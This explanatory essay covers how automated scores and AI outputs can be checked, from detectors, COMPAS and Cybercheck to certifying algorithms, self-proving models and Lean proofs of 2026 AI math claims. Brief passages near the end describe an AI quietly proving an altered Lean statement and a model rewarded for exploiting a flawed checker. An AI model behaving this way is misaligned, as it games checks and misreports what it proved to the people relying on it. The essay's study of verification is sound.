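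Calibration is also not enough to make a score useful. If 5% of the essays at a school are machine-written, a program that gives every essay a score of 5% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify which ones are. A score can also be right on average but wrong for a recognizable group. Suppose 1,000 essays receive a score of 87%, and 870 of them are machine-written. Native speakers submitted 800 of the essays, of which 752 (94%) are machine-written. Students writing in a second language submitted the other 200, of which only 118 (59%) are machine-written, so 82 of these students' essays are their own work despite the 87% score. A vendor who supplies a score should therefore also supply the test behind it, including how many cases it covered, where they came from, and how the results differed between groups.

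### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the true one. For example, a program might sort photographs of skin into diagnoses and give each diagnosis a probability. The developer sets aside *n* photographs that were not used in training and whose diagnoses doctors have established. For each one she computes *sᵢ*, which is 1 minus the program's probability for the true diagnosis, so *sᵢ* is close to 1 when that probability is low. She then chooses an acceptable error rate α and finds *q*, the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of these values. With 99 photographs and α = 10%, *q* is the 90th smallest.

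For a new photograph, the set *C(X)* contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 1 − *q*. If *q* is 0.85 and the program gives melanoma 55%, a harmless mole 30% and a wart 10%, the set is melanoma and mole. The guarantee is

P(*Y* ∈ *C(X)*) ≥ 1 − α.

If the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 99, its *s* is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so *s* has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than *q*. This is true however the program works and however good it is, but a poor program will produce large sets.

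The 90% is an average over patients. If the sets contain the true diagnosis for all of 800 easy patients and half of 200 difficult ones, the guarantee holds because 900 of 1,000 sets are right, but the sets for difficult patients are right only half the time. Barber and colleagues (2021), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, proved that no method can guarantee the rate for each kind of patient without further assumptions, unless it returns sets too large to be useful. The guarantee also fails if the new patients differ from the old ones, for example because another clinic uses a different camera. A set of diagnoses is still more useful to a doctor than "melanoma, 55%", because it shows her which possibilities she has to tell apart, and a biopsy can provide the evidence to do so.

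### AI-writing detectors

A low error rate can still lead to more false accusations than people might expect. In a hypothetical example, a college runs 1,000 essays through a detector, and 50 of them are AI-written. The detector catches 80% of those 50 and wrongly flags 1% of the essays that students wrote themselves.

| | AI-written | Written by the student | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 9.5 | 49.5 |
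| Not flagged | 10 | 940.5 | 950.5 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The detector flags about 50 essays and is wrong about nearly one in five of them (9.5 / 49.5 = 19%). Nothing in the output shows which students it flagged wrongly.

The share of wrong flags depends on how many students use AI. If 500 of the 1,000 essays were AI-written, the same detector would flag 400 of them and 5 honest ones, so about 1% of its flags would be wrong. If only 10 were AI-written, more than half of the flags would be wrong. The detector is 80 times as likely to flag an AI-written essay as an honest one (80% against 1%), and this likelihood ratio is the only information a flag provides. To work out the chance that a flagged student used AI, the college also needs to know how common AI use was, which it probably doesn't.

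AI-text detectors vary widely in accuracy, and the good ones have improved. Liang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of these human-written essays as AI-written. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one on almost 2,000 human passages and on AI-written counterparts. The commercial detectors did much better, and the best, Pangram, made almost no mistakes on medium and long passages. But the passages were texts such as product reviews, news articles and résumés. A student essay that mixes the student's own sentences with a chatbot's is harder to classify, and there may be no agreed answer to whether it is "AI-written" at all.

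Turnitin says its false positive rate is below 1% for documents in which it attributes more than 20% of the text to AI, and it no longer shows a figure below 20%. Vanderbilt University calculated in 2023 that a 1% rate would have meant about 750 false accusations among the 75,000 papers it had submitted to Turnitin the year before, and it switched the detector off.

Other universities have since done the same. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation (2025) reported that Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 allegations of misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI, and dismissed around a quarter of all referrals after investigating. The university asked some of the accused for handwritten notes and internet search histories, and it dropped Turnitin's detector in March 2025. The University of Cape Town stopped using AI detection scores in October 2025, and Curtin University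 in Perth announced that it would stop from January 2026. Newspapers reported early in 2026 that a New York judge had ordered Adelphi University to clear the record of a student it had disciplined over an essay that Turnitin's software attributed to AI.

Many institutions still use AI-text detectors, and a flag from one with a very low error rate can be a sensible reason to look further. The university should then look at evidence about the essay, such as saved drafts or a conversation in which the student explains the argument. But if it demands that evidence only from students it has already accused, a student who kept no notes has to disprove the detector's score.

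### COMPAS and *State v. Loomis*

In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, believed that Eric Loomis had been the driver in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. His sentencing report included a COMPAS risk assessment, whose three bars showed a high risk of reoffending before trial, of reoffending in general, and of violence. The report also included a warning against using the scores to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to eleven years, six of them in confinement.

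According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that a defendant has a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and that he couldn't check the accuracy of his scores without knowing how the program weighed the factors. Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, treated this as a trade secret and disclosed neither the weights nor how the program determines the scores. Loomis's expert witness testified that the sentencing court didn't know whether the program had compared him with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

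Loomis received the scores and a list of 21 questions with the answers entered for him. The list recorded, for instance, 12 earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. The Wisconsin Supreme Court thought this was enough, because he could verify the answers, he could argue that other information showed the scores to be wrong, and the judge had seen nothing that he hadn't. The court therefore distinguished his case from older ones in which a judge had relied on a report that the defendant never saw.

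The list made the inputs verifiable. If it had recorded 12 arrests instead of 2, Loomis could have proved the error from public records. But he could not have found out whether the correction would lower his score from a 10 to a 4 or leave it unchanged. He also could not test the prediction, because the assessment made none about him in particular. According to the court, COMPAS predicts how people with a similar history tend to behave, not the specific likelihood that an individual will reoffend. A formula he could work through by hand would have shown him how a correction changed his score, but it would not have given him a prediction about himself to test.

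All seven justices upheld the sentence. They held that a judge may consider COMPAS scores, but not to set the severity of a sentence or to decide whether to imprison someone, and not as the determining factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community. It helped the state that the trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. From then on, every report with a COMPAS assessment had to warn the judge about four things:

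- Northpointe has kept the weighing of factors and the calculation of scores secret.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether it classifies too many minority offenders as high-risk.
- Its users must keep monitoring and adjusting it as populations change.

The second warning matters most here. If nobody can check a score in the single case, trust in it has to come from its record over many cases, and in Wisconsin there was no such record. Studies from elsewhere had mixed results. One from New York found the accuracy satisfactory. A 2007 report to California's prison department could not recommend the tool for individuals, and a 2010 study for the same department found it reliable, although the scale for violence fell short of the conventional standard. The Wisconsin Supreme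 Court said it was in no position to evaluate this research. It is hard to see how a trial judge would do better, or how she would decide how far to discount a score because "some studies" have raised questions.

The news organization ProPublica raised one of those questions when it reported that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, COMPAS was far more likely to wrongly rate black defendants as high-risk than white ones. Northpointe disputed the analysis. Part of their disagreement is mathematical, because a score can indicate the same chance of reoffending in two groups and still produce very different error rates. Suppose that in both groups 60% of people rated "high" reoffend and 20% of people rated "low" do, and that the tool rates 750 of 1,000 people in group A as high but 250 of 1,000 in group B.

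| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Do not reoffend but rated "high" | 300 | 100 |
| Share of non-reoffenders rated "high" | 60% | 14% |

The ratings are equally well calibrated for both groups, yet a person in group A who will never reoffend is four times as likely to get a "high" as such a person in the other group. The defendant can't discover either fact from his three bars, but an outsider with enough records can, even without seeing the program's code.

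The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. The company's successor, equivant, presented the ruling as a success in *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, stressing that Wisconsin could continue to use COMPAS to aid sentencing. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) pointed out that the tool's developer said he hadn't designed it for that purpose. In *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence for American judges, Baker and Hobart (2025) advise judges to find out first how someone proposes to use a model and whether its designers meant it for that use.

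### Cybercheck

Cybercheck, a product of the Canadian company Global Intelligence, came with much less information than COMPAS, which had a list of its inputs. For as little as $309 a case, it gave police a report that placed a suspect near a crime scene. The company's founder, Adam Mosher, has testified that more than 700 algorithms search public data for a person's "cyber profile" (names, email addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers) and work out which wireless networks the profile has interacted with. Wired's *This AI Tool Helped Convict People of Murder* (2024) followed the reports through more than a dozen investigations.

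In one of them, police in Akron, Ohio, suspected Phillip Mendoza of a fatal shooting on August 2, 2020. Location data from his phone company and from Google did not place him at the scene. Two years later, a Cybercheck report placed him there with "93.13 percent accuracy". His lawyer, Donald Malarcik, then noticed that the report was about August 20, apparently because someone at the police department had typed the wrong date. Cybercheck later produced a second report with the right date. Everything else in it was the same, including the networks, the time of day and the 93.13% figure.

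The typing error was an accidental test of the tool. If the percentage depended on evidence about where Mendoza was on a given night, moving the date by 18 days should have changed it. Global Intelligence stands by both reports and told Wired that it is not uncommon to find the same profile with the same device at a location on another date. Mendoza later pleaded guilty, so the police may well have had the right man, but that would not make the percentage any more meaningful.

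Nobody could go back and check the material behind Cybercheck's findings, because Cybercheck doesn't keep it. Mosher has testified that the system does not record where its data come from, how it connects them, or how it calculates its accuracy figures. He said it would be unrealistic to store everything it searches, which amounts to zettabytes of data (a zettabyte is more than a trillion gigabytes). He also argued that there is no need to show how Cybercheck reached its results, because a skilled investigator with the report would reach the same ones from public sources. Rob Lee, an expert on open-source investigation at the SANS Institute, a training organization, reviewed reports for Wired and disagreed. He said an investigator could learn that a device contacted a wireless network only by intercepting the signal or having access to the device or the network's logs, none of which is public.

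Some reports did contain claims that the police could check, and several of those claims failed the check. Cybercheck linked one suspect to an email account that, according to the email provider, had never existed. It placed another person's profile on a router at a house in Aurora, Colorado, but the person who had lived there for more than 20 years had never had a router by that name. In a Texas murder case, it named a wireless printer near the scene, but nobody could find the printer by the time of the hearing, and the prosecutor withdrew the report. Mosher had testified that only one search in 2,900 gave a wrong location. He has not shown how he could know that, and the police who complained would presumably put the error rate higher. Some of the leads were good. Police in Illinois received a report that placed a missing girl and her mother in Oregon, but they couldn't use it to get a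 search warrant because it came without supporting evidence.

In the Ohio case *State v. Rankin* (Court of Appeals, 2024), defense lawyers asked for the material they would need to test the report: the software, the algorithms, the sources that placed Javion Rankin near a murder, and the data behind the accuracy figures. The trial judge ordered the state to hand over the software and everything used to reach the conclusion. Prosecutors replied that they had supplied or would supply everything except the algorithms, which they didn't have and could not get. The judge excluded the report. The appeals court reversed her because she had also tried to replicate the report's results herself with Google, and a judge may not investigate the facts on her own.

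A week earlier the same court had decided *State v. Carr* (2024), about two brothers charged with murder. Mosher told the trial judge under oath that he wouldn't "blindly" send his technology to anyone, even under a protective order. He said that in another case he had offered to spend days with the defense's experts and show them how it worked. The judge gave the state 48 hours and then excluded the evidence. The Ohio Court of Appeals found the exclusion too severe. The defense had waited until two weeks before trial to complain to the court and had never served Mosher with a subpoena, and the judge could have postponed the trial or held a hearing on the method. The appeals court did not decide in either case whether Cybercheck works.

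Malarcik says the code that experts saw in another case was a couple of hundred lines for searching public websites, although Mosher had spoken of a million lines. Mosher and the company did not respond to Wired about this. Prosecutors in Akron's county withdrew the reports in Mendoza's case and three others. A New York judge barred Cybercheck evidence because, according to The Week's *Questions arise over the use of an AI crime-fighting tool*, prosecutors hadn't shown that it was reliable or well accepted. In two Ohio trials where the defense never challenged the reports, juries convicted both men of murder, and the convictions were upheld on appeal.

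### DNA software and access to source code

TrueAllele, a program for interpreting DNA from several people mixed together, is a much stronger case for the vendor. Its maker, Cybergenetics, has refused to release the source code. Its chief executive, Mark Perlin, says that scientists test software on real data and don't read code. In 2016 he counted thirty validation studies, seven of them published after peer review. Courts in Pennsylvania and Ohio have refused to give defendants the code. Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele Casework Ruled Admissible in Ohio Daubert Challenge* reports that the Ohio judge also found the program reliable after a Daubert challenge, in which the judge decides whether the science behind expert testimony is sound enough to admit.

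Perlin is right that testing is the better evidence of how often a program is correct. A laboratory can mix DNA from known people and see whether the program identifies them, which nobody can do with a prediction about a defendant's future. But a program may do well on the mixtures in thirty studies and fail on a kind that none of them covered, such as one with more contributors or less DNA. An expert who has the code can look for such a weakness and rerun the analysis of this defendant's sample with different settings.

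A New Jersey appeals court accepted that argument in 2021, in the case of a defendant named Pickett. According to the Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (2021), the court ruled that when the prosecution's expert relies on novel software of this kind, a defendant who shows a particularized need may obtain the source code and development documents. The judge saw the alternative as accepting the company's assertions about reliability unconditionally.

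In *Artificial Intelligence as Evidence*, Grimm, Grossman and Cormack (2021) tell courts to establish an AI system's validity and reliability. Validity is how accurately the system does what it is designed to do, and reliability is how consistently it produces accurate results in similar circumstances. TrueAllele's studies address both, while Cybercheck's customers had little evidence of either beyond Mosher's assurances. Even a valid and reliable system could be wrong about the person on trial. At sentencing, a court might not require evidence of either. Loomis argued that COMPAS would fail a Daubert test, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court didn't consider the argument because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing.

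### What the law requires with a decision

Outside the criminal courts, several laws require organizations to give people more than a score. The main ones are the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's AI Act, and two American credit laws, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act. They differ in who gets the information and what that person can do with it.

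| Rule | What it provides | Can the affected person check the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Her own data, and meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision | She can check the data and, in part, how they led to the result |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person to review the decision, and a chance to contest it | Only through the reviewer |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Instructions on a system's accuracy and limits, for the organization using it | No |
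| AI Act, Article 14 | A human overseer who can interpret and override the output | No, though the overseer may be able to |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | No, she learns the grounds |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The specific principal reasons for refusing credit | No, she learns the grounds |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | The score used, its key factors, and access to the credit report | She can check and dispute the data |

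American credit law comes closest to banning the bare score. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender may not tell a rejected applicant merely that she failed to reach a qualifying score. It has to name the principal reasons, such as late payments or too little income. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in 2022 that a lender can't excuse itself by saying its algorithm is too complex to explain. From the reasons alone, the applicant can't tell whether they determined the score or whether she would have repaid the loan. But if the lender used a credit report, she can get a free copy. If the report lists a payment as late that she made on time, she can dispute the entry, and the credit agency has to investigate. Her position is roughly that of Loomis with his 21 answers, except that she also has a procedure for correcting errors.

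In Europe, Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them significantly, with exceptions for contracts, consent and authorization by law. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Credit agencies used to argue that they only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. In the SCHUFA case (2023), a woman whom a bank had refused a loan asked Germany's largest credit agency how it had scored her. The agency told her the score and the outlines of the method but kept the weights secret. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise only the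 bank would have had to explain the decision to her, and it lacked the information the agency held.

The court explained what counts as meaningful in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because a credit agency's automated assessment found her not creditworthy. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the agency actually applied to her data. Giving her the algorithm or a description of every step would not satisfy this duty, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might. Of the duties discussed here, this one comes closest to requiring a checkable claim. An auditor could run the program to check a statement such as "With one fewer missed payment you would have been accepted." This would show how the program behaves, but not whether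 the customer would have paid her bill.

Under the same ruling, a company that claims trade secrecy must still show the disputed information to an outsider, either the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. No court provided for such a review in Loomis's case.

The AI Act's requirements apply mostly to organizations. Article 13 requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, to design them so that the organizations using them can interpret the output. The makers must also supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and when it may fail. Article 14 requires that human overseers be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. An overseer who sees only scores can reverse them, but has no particular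 reason to reverse one rather than another. The Act doesn't generally require a system to supply evidence for each output.

These duties were due to apply in August 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), they will now apply from December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 86, the right to an explanation, is in another chapter of the Act, and the original proposal for the delay did not mention it. But Article 86 covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the proposal postponed the rules that define those systems. It is doubtful whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027, and until then a European who wants to know why a program turned her down will have to use the GDPR.

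## Attaching a certificate that a simple check can confirm

For many problems in mathematics and computing, a program can supply a certificate with its answer. Computer scientists call such a program a certifying algorithm. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2013) defines it as an algorithm that takes an input *x* and returns an output *y* together with a witness *w*. A separate program, the checker, reads all three and accepts them only if *w* proves that *y* is a correct output for *x*. No law could require a lender to supply such a proof that an applicant won't repay a loan, because nobody has one.

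The method depends on a mathematical fact that someone has to prove once for each kind of problem:

if *φ(x)* and *W(x, y, w)*, then *ψ(x, y)*.

Here *φ(x)* means that *x* is a legitimate input, *W(x, y, w)* means that the witness *w* passes the test, and *ψ(x, y)* means that *y* is correct for *x*. The checker also has to carry out the test *W* properly. It doesn't matter how the program found *y* and *w*.

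### The greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462

The greatest common divisor of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both without a remainder. Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21, and supplies the numbers −3 and 7 as a witness. A person can check this with a pencil:

- 1071 = 51 × 21
- 462 = 22 × 21
- −3 × 1071 + 7 × 462 = −3213 + 3234 = 21

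The two divisions show that 21 divides both numbers, and the last line shows that no larger number does. Any number that divides both 1071 and 462 also divides −3 × 1071 and 7 × 462, so it divides their sum, 21, and can't be larger than 21. This argument holds even if the program is full of bugs or its maker wants to deceive the user.

The checker needs all three lines. If the program had answered 7, both divisions would work, but no witness would satisfy the equation, because adding multiples of 1071 and 462 always gives a multiple of 21. If it had answered 42, the witness −6 and 14 would satisfy the equation, but 42 doesn't divide 1071. The checker must also require a positive answer, since −21 with the witness 3 and −7 passes all the other checks.

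The witness costs the program almost nothing. Euclid's algorithm, the usual method, divides repeatedly and keeps the remainders:

- 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
- 462 = 3 × 147 + 21
- 147 = 7 × 21

Working backwards gives 21 = 462 − 3 × 147 = 462 − 3 × (1071 − 2 × 462) = −3 × 1071 + 7 × 462. An extended version of the algorithm keeps track of these multipliers as it goes.

If the program returned 21 with the numbers −3 and 6, the checker would reject the output even though 21 is right. A rejection means only that this witness doesn't prove this answer.

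### How LEDA's developers used certificates

The developers of LEDA, a widely used software library, turned to certificates after releasing programs that gave wrong answers. Many of LEDA's programs work on graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. One program tested whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow, 2019) reports that the original test classified some planar graphs as non-planar.

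Around 1995 the developers rewrote the LEDA library with certifying algorithms. If the new test finds a graph planar, it returns a layout without crossings. If it finds the graph non-planar, it returns a part of the graph that matches one of two patterns that can't be drawn without a crossing. A planar graph contains neither pattern, so if the test repeated the old mistake of calling a planar graph non-planar, its certificate would fail the check. By 2010 users had found no errors in LEDA's graph algorithms for several years.

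One of the checkers had a mistake in it, although the developers had thought the checkers were too simple to be wrong. It checked the answers of a program that forms as many pairs as possible from a list of allowed pairs. Suppose Ann is willing to work with Ben, Cal or Dee, and no one else is willing to work together. Only one pair can be formed, and the certificate is the fact that every allowed pair includes Ann. The checker used this to confirm that one pair was the maximum, but it never checked that the pair was on the list, so it would have accepted Ben and Cal.

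Alkassar and colleagues found the omission when they tried to prove mathematically that the checker was correct. The description of the pairing algorithm and its code takes up 15 pages, while the checker fits on one, so it was feasible to prove the checker correct long before anyone did so for the algorithm. But their proof covers a translation of the checker into another programming language, so LEDA's users still have to trust that the original does the same thing.

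### Models that learn to prove their answers

A neural network can learn to supply the same kind of witness, even though nobody can follow how it does so. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) calls such a model self-proving. A person first writes a checker for one task and proves that it is sound, meaning that for every input it accepts a wrong answer with probability at most *s*, whatever the model does. For some tasks the checker has to query the model over several rounds, using random choices, and *s* is small but not zero. For greatest common divisors it only has to do the arithmetic above, and *s* is 0.

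Amit and colleagues define a model's verifiability β as the share of typical inputs for which the checker accepts the model's answer. The share of its answers that are correct must then be at least β − *s*. The user can run the checker on the one answer she has instead of relying on this average.

"Models That Prove Their Own Correctness" reports on three ways of training a model to prove its answers. In transcript learning, the model imitates examples of correct answers with valid witnesses. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model produces its own answers and witnesses, and training reinforces those the checker accepts. This method needs no examples, but the model must already succeed some of the time. In annotated transcript learning, the examples also include some steps of Euclid's algorithm that lead to the witness.

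The experiment used pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and a small language model with 6.3 million parameters. The results on 1,000 new pairs were as follows.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated transcript learning | 98.6% | 96.0% |

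The model learned to give correct answers much more easily than to prove them. After plain transcript learning, the checker rejected 39.7% of the answers, although only 1.2% were wrong. About 97% of the rejected answers were therefore correct, and a user who treated every rejection as an error would have discarded hundreds of correct answers. Verifier feedback helped but took four million rounds of training, while training on annotated examples achieved more in 100,000. The model trained on annotated examples also proved answers for pairs that need more of Euclid's steps than its examples had shown, so it had learned more than how to copy those steps.

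The experiment shows that a model can be trained to produce a certificate as well as an answer. The task didn't need a neural network, since Euclid's algorithm always finds the greatest common divisor, and the experiment doesn't show how well the method works on hard problems. The method currently requires a separate model for each task. It also works only where someone can write a sound checker, so it can't be applied to the claim that gentamicin damaged Mrs. Lee's kidneys.

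Developers now widely use verifier feedback to train large language models, usually calling the method reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. This makes flaws in checkers more serious. A model trained against LEDA's pairing checker would be rewarded for inventing pairs and might learn to do it, whereas a hand-written program has no tendency to find that gap.

### Certificates for human eyes

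A manager or a judge may have to accept a claim about a network without being able to run a checker. Förster, Klesen and colleagues (2024) propose visual certificates, drawings designed to let a viewer confirm one property of a network. They compare their use to a trial in which a prosecutor presents the drawing, a defense lawyer looks for reasons to doubt it, and a judge decides.

In one example, a network administrator wants money for new hardware because two parts of the company's network would lose contact if a single switch failed. She shows her manager a drawing with all the devices in a circle, but he can't tell whether every connection between the two parts runs through the switch. A second drawing separates the two parts and puts the switch between them. The engineer who designed the network objects that another cable could be hidden behind the switch. The administrator moves the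 switch down, which shows that there is no cable behind it, and the engineer drops the objection.

In another example, a prosecutor wants to show that money transfers connect all the members of a criminal network. A drawing of every transfer is so tangled that the defense can argue it shows two separate groups drawn on top of each other. The prosecutor therefore highlights just enough transfers to link everyone and arranges them outward from the center so that no highlighted lines cross. The judge can now follow a path from any suspect to any other.

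These two drawings require different amounts of trust. The judge only needs to know that the highlighted transfers took place, and she can confirm that from bank records. The manager needs to know that no cable is missing from the drawing. He can't tell that by looking at it, so he has to trust the administrator's inventory, just as a teacher has to trust plagiarism software that reports no matches.

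Drawings can also help with problems that are hard for computers, such as finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once. Förster and colleagues suggest showing the network as a grid with a row and a column for each point, in the order of the trip, and coloring a cell if the trip uses the link between its two points. A valid trip appears as an unbroken diagonal line, with colored cells in two corners for the link back to the start. A viewer can spot a gap in the diagonal even when the grid is very large.

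### What a proof in Lean establishes

Most mathematical theorems have no witness as short as −3 and 7, but a proof can serve as a certificate if its author writes it so that a computer can check every step. Many mathematicians now do this in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. A person or an AI system writes definitions, a theorem statement and a proof. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each one follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results.

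Mistakes in the tools around the kernel don't put the result at risk. An AI system may write a thousand bad proofs before a good one, and the kernel will reject all the bad ones. Isabelle, an older proof assistant, has the same design. Abdulaziz and colleagues explain that bugs in the tools around Isabelle's kernel can make it refuse a proof but can't make it accept a false theorem.

Someone who relies on a Lean proof still has to trust the kernel and the computer that runs it. This is a modest risk, and a cautious reader can reduce it by checking the proof with a second, independently written kernel. The reader also has to look for gaps. Lean allows an author to write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and accepts the statement with a warning. An author can also declare any assumption to be an axiom, even the theorem itself. Lean has a command that lists all the axioms a theorem depends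 on, including any use of "sorry", so checking for both takes only a moment.

Checking that the formal statement means what its author intended takes longer. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *x*, *y* and *z* satisfy *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* = *zⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. If the author of a formal version leaves out "positive", then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ refutes it. The kernel will correctly accept this refutation, but it has no bearing on Fermat's theorem. Lean's conventions can also mislead. For the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, so a statement copied from a textbook may be false in Lean or mean something else. When an AI system can't get a proof through the kernel, it may alter the statement slightly and prove the altered version instead.

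Lean's users are aware of the problem. In a discussion among the Lean community (2025) about an AI agent that had formalized a strong version of the prime number theorem, one user asked how its developers had ensured that the definitions and statements in Lean matched the human-written plan. Lean also has a public leaderboard for AI-written proofs, where new problems are carefully reviewed and a program then checks the submitted solutions.

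The reviewer has to read the statement and every definition it depends on, but she can skip the proof, which is usually far longer. She can also test the definitions by proving simple facts about them. For example, a definition of "prime" that excludes 7 or admits 8 is wrong.

### The AI mathematics claims of 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI announced *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results its models had produced on long-standing open problems. Quartz (2026) reported that Lean proofs accompanied all ten and contained no "sorry", which it took to mean that every step was verified. The absence of "sorry" is good evidence, but it doesn't rule out an added axiom or a wrong statement.

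A Lean proof also can't show that a result is new. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly, although OpenAI had said no one had made progress on the problems for at least a decade.

On September 8, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) made a much larger claim. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million to whoever settles whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit. OpenAI says that its unreleased model proved that a singularity can form. NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours* reports that the written proof is 165 pages long and that translating it into Lean and verifying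 it took another 17 hours, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model.

The wording of the formal statement matters because it determines what the proof establishes. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the institute poses the problem in four versions, and OpenAI claims to have proved the two that amount to a disproof. The claimed proof concerns a fluid that starts at rest and is driven by a smooth force. If the formal statement accidentally allowed a force with sudden jolts, the proof would establish much less. Before reading the 165 pages, a mathematician could compare the Lean definitions of smoothness, energy and permitted forces with the institute's text. If they match, and the proof passes the kernel without extra axioms, an error in the argument is very unlikely.

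In news coverage on the day of the announcement, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the problem as solved but called the result controversial, while Stan's *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (2026) took the opposite view. OpenAI's announcement does link to both the written proof and the Lean files, so outsiders can examine them.

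The claim has no official recognition yet. The institute requires a solution to appear in a suitable publication, stay published for at least two years and win general acceptance among mathematicians, so it can't award the prize before September 2028. OpenAI says it won't claim the money. A month after the announcement, Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* still reported the solution as a claim by OpenAI.

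There is also a dispute about credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year, partly with OpenAI's tools, and have published their own Lean proofs. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on their drafts and says he got no answer. OpenAI says its researchers and agents didn't see the work before its release, but it accepts that its models may have benefited from records of how the two mathematicians used its products, with identifying details removed. Lean can't settle this, because its kernel doesn't check where a proof came from.

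On October 6 OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, which came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results, so they aren't 722 separate discoveries. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. If each family has one main result, roughly 155 have a Lean proof and 215 don't. OpenAI plans to add more Lean proofs and warns that the results without one could contain errors.

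The warning was justified within a day, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on October 7 because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. The kernel is meant to catch errors like a wrong sign, which human referees can miss in a long calculation.

International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the most ambitious claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Mathematicians have not confirmed these claims. Anyone who wants to rely on one should look for its Lean proof in OpenAI's repository and read the statement there, because the 42% figure is no guide to a particular result.

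OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians before the release. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that the group recommends formal proofs wherever possible, but that its advice is not an endorsement of the results. The group has also asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models that other researchers can't use. With a certificate, researchers can more easily check a theorem even if they can't use the model that produced it.

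### Software tests as incomplete certificates

Programmers rarely prove that their code is correct. They usually run it on selected inputs and compare the results with what they expect. A passed test shows that the code worked on that input, but correct code must work on every input.

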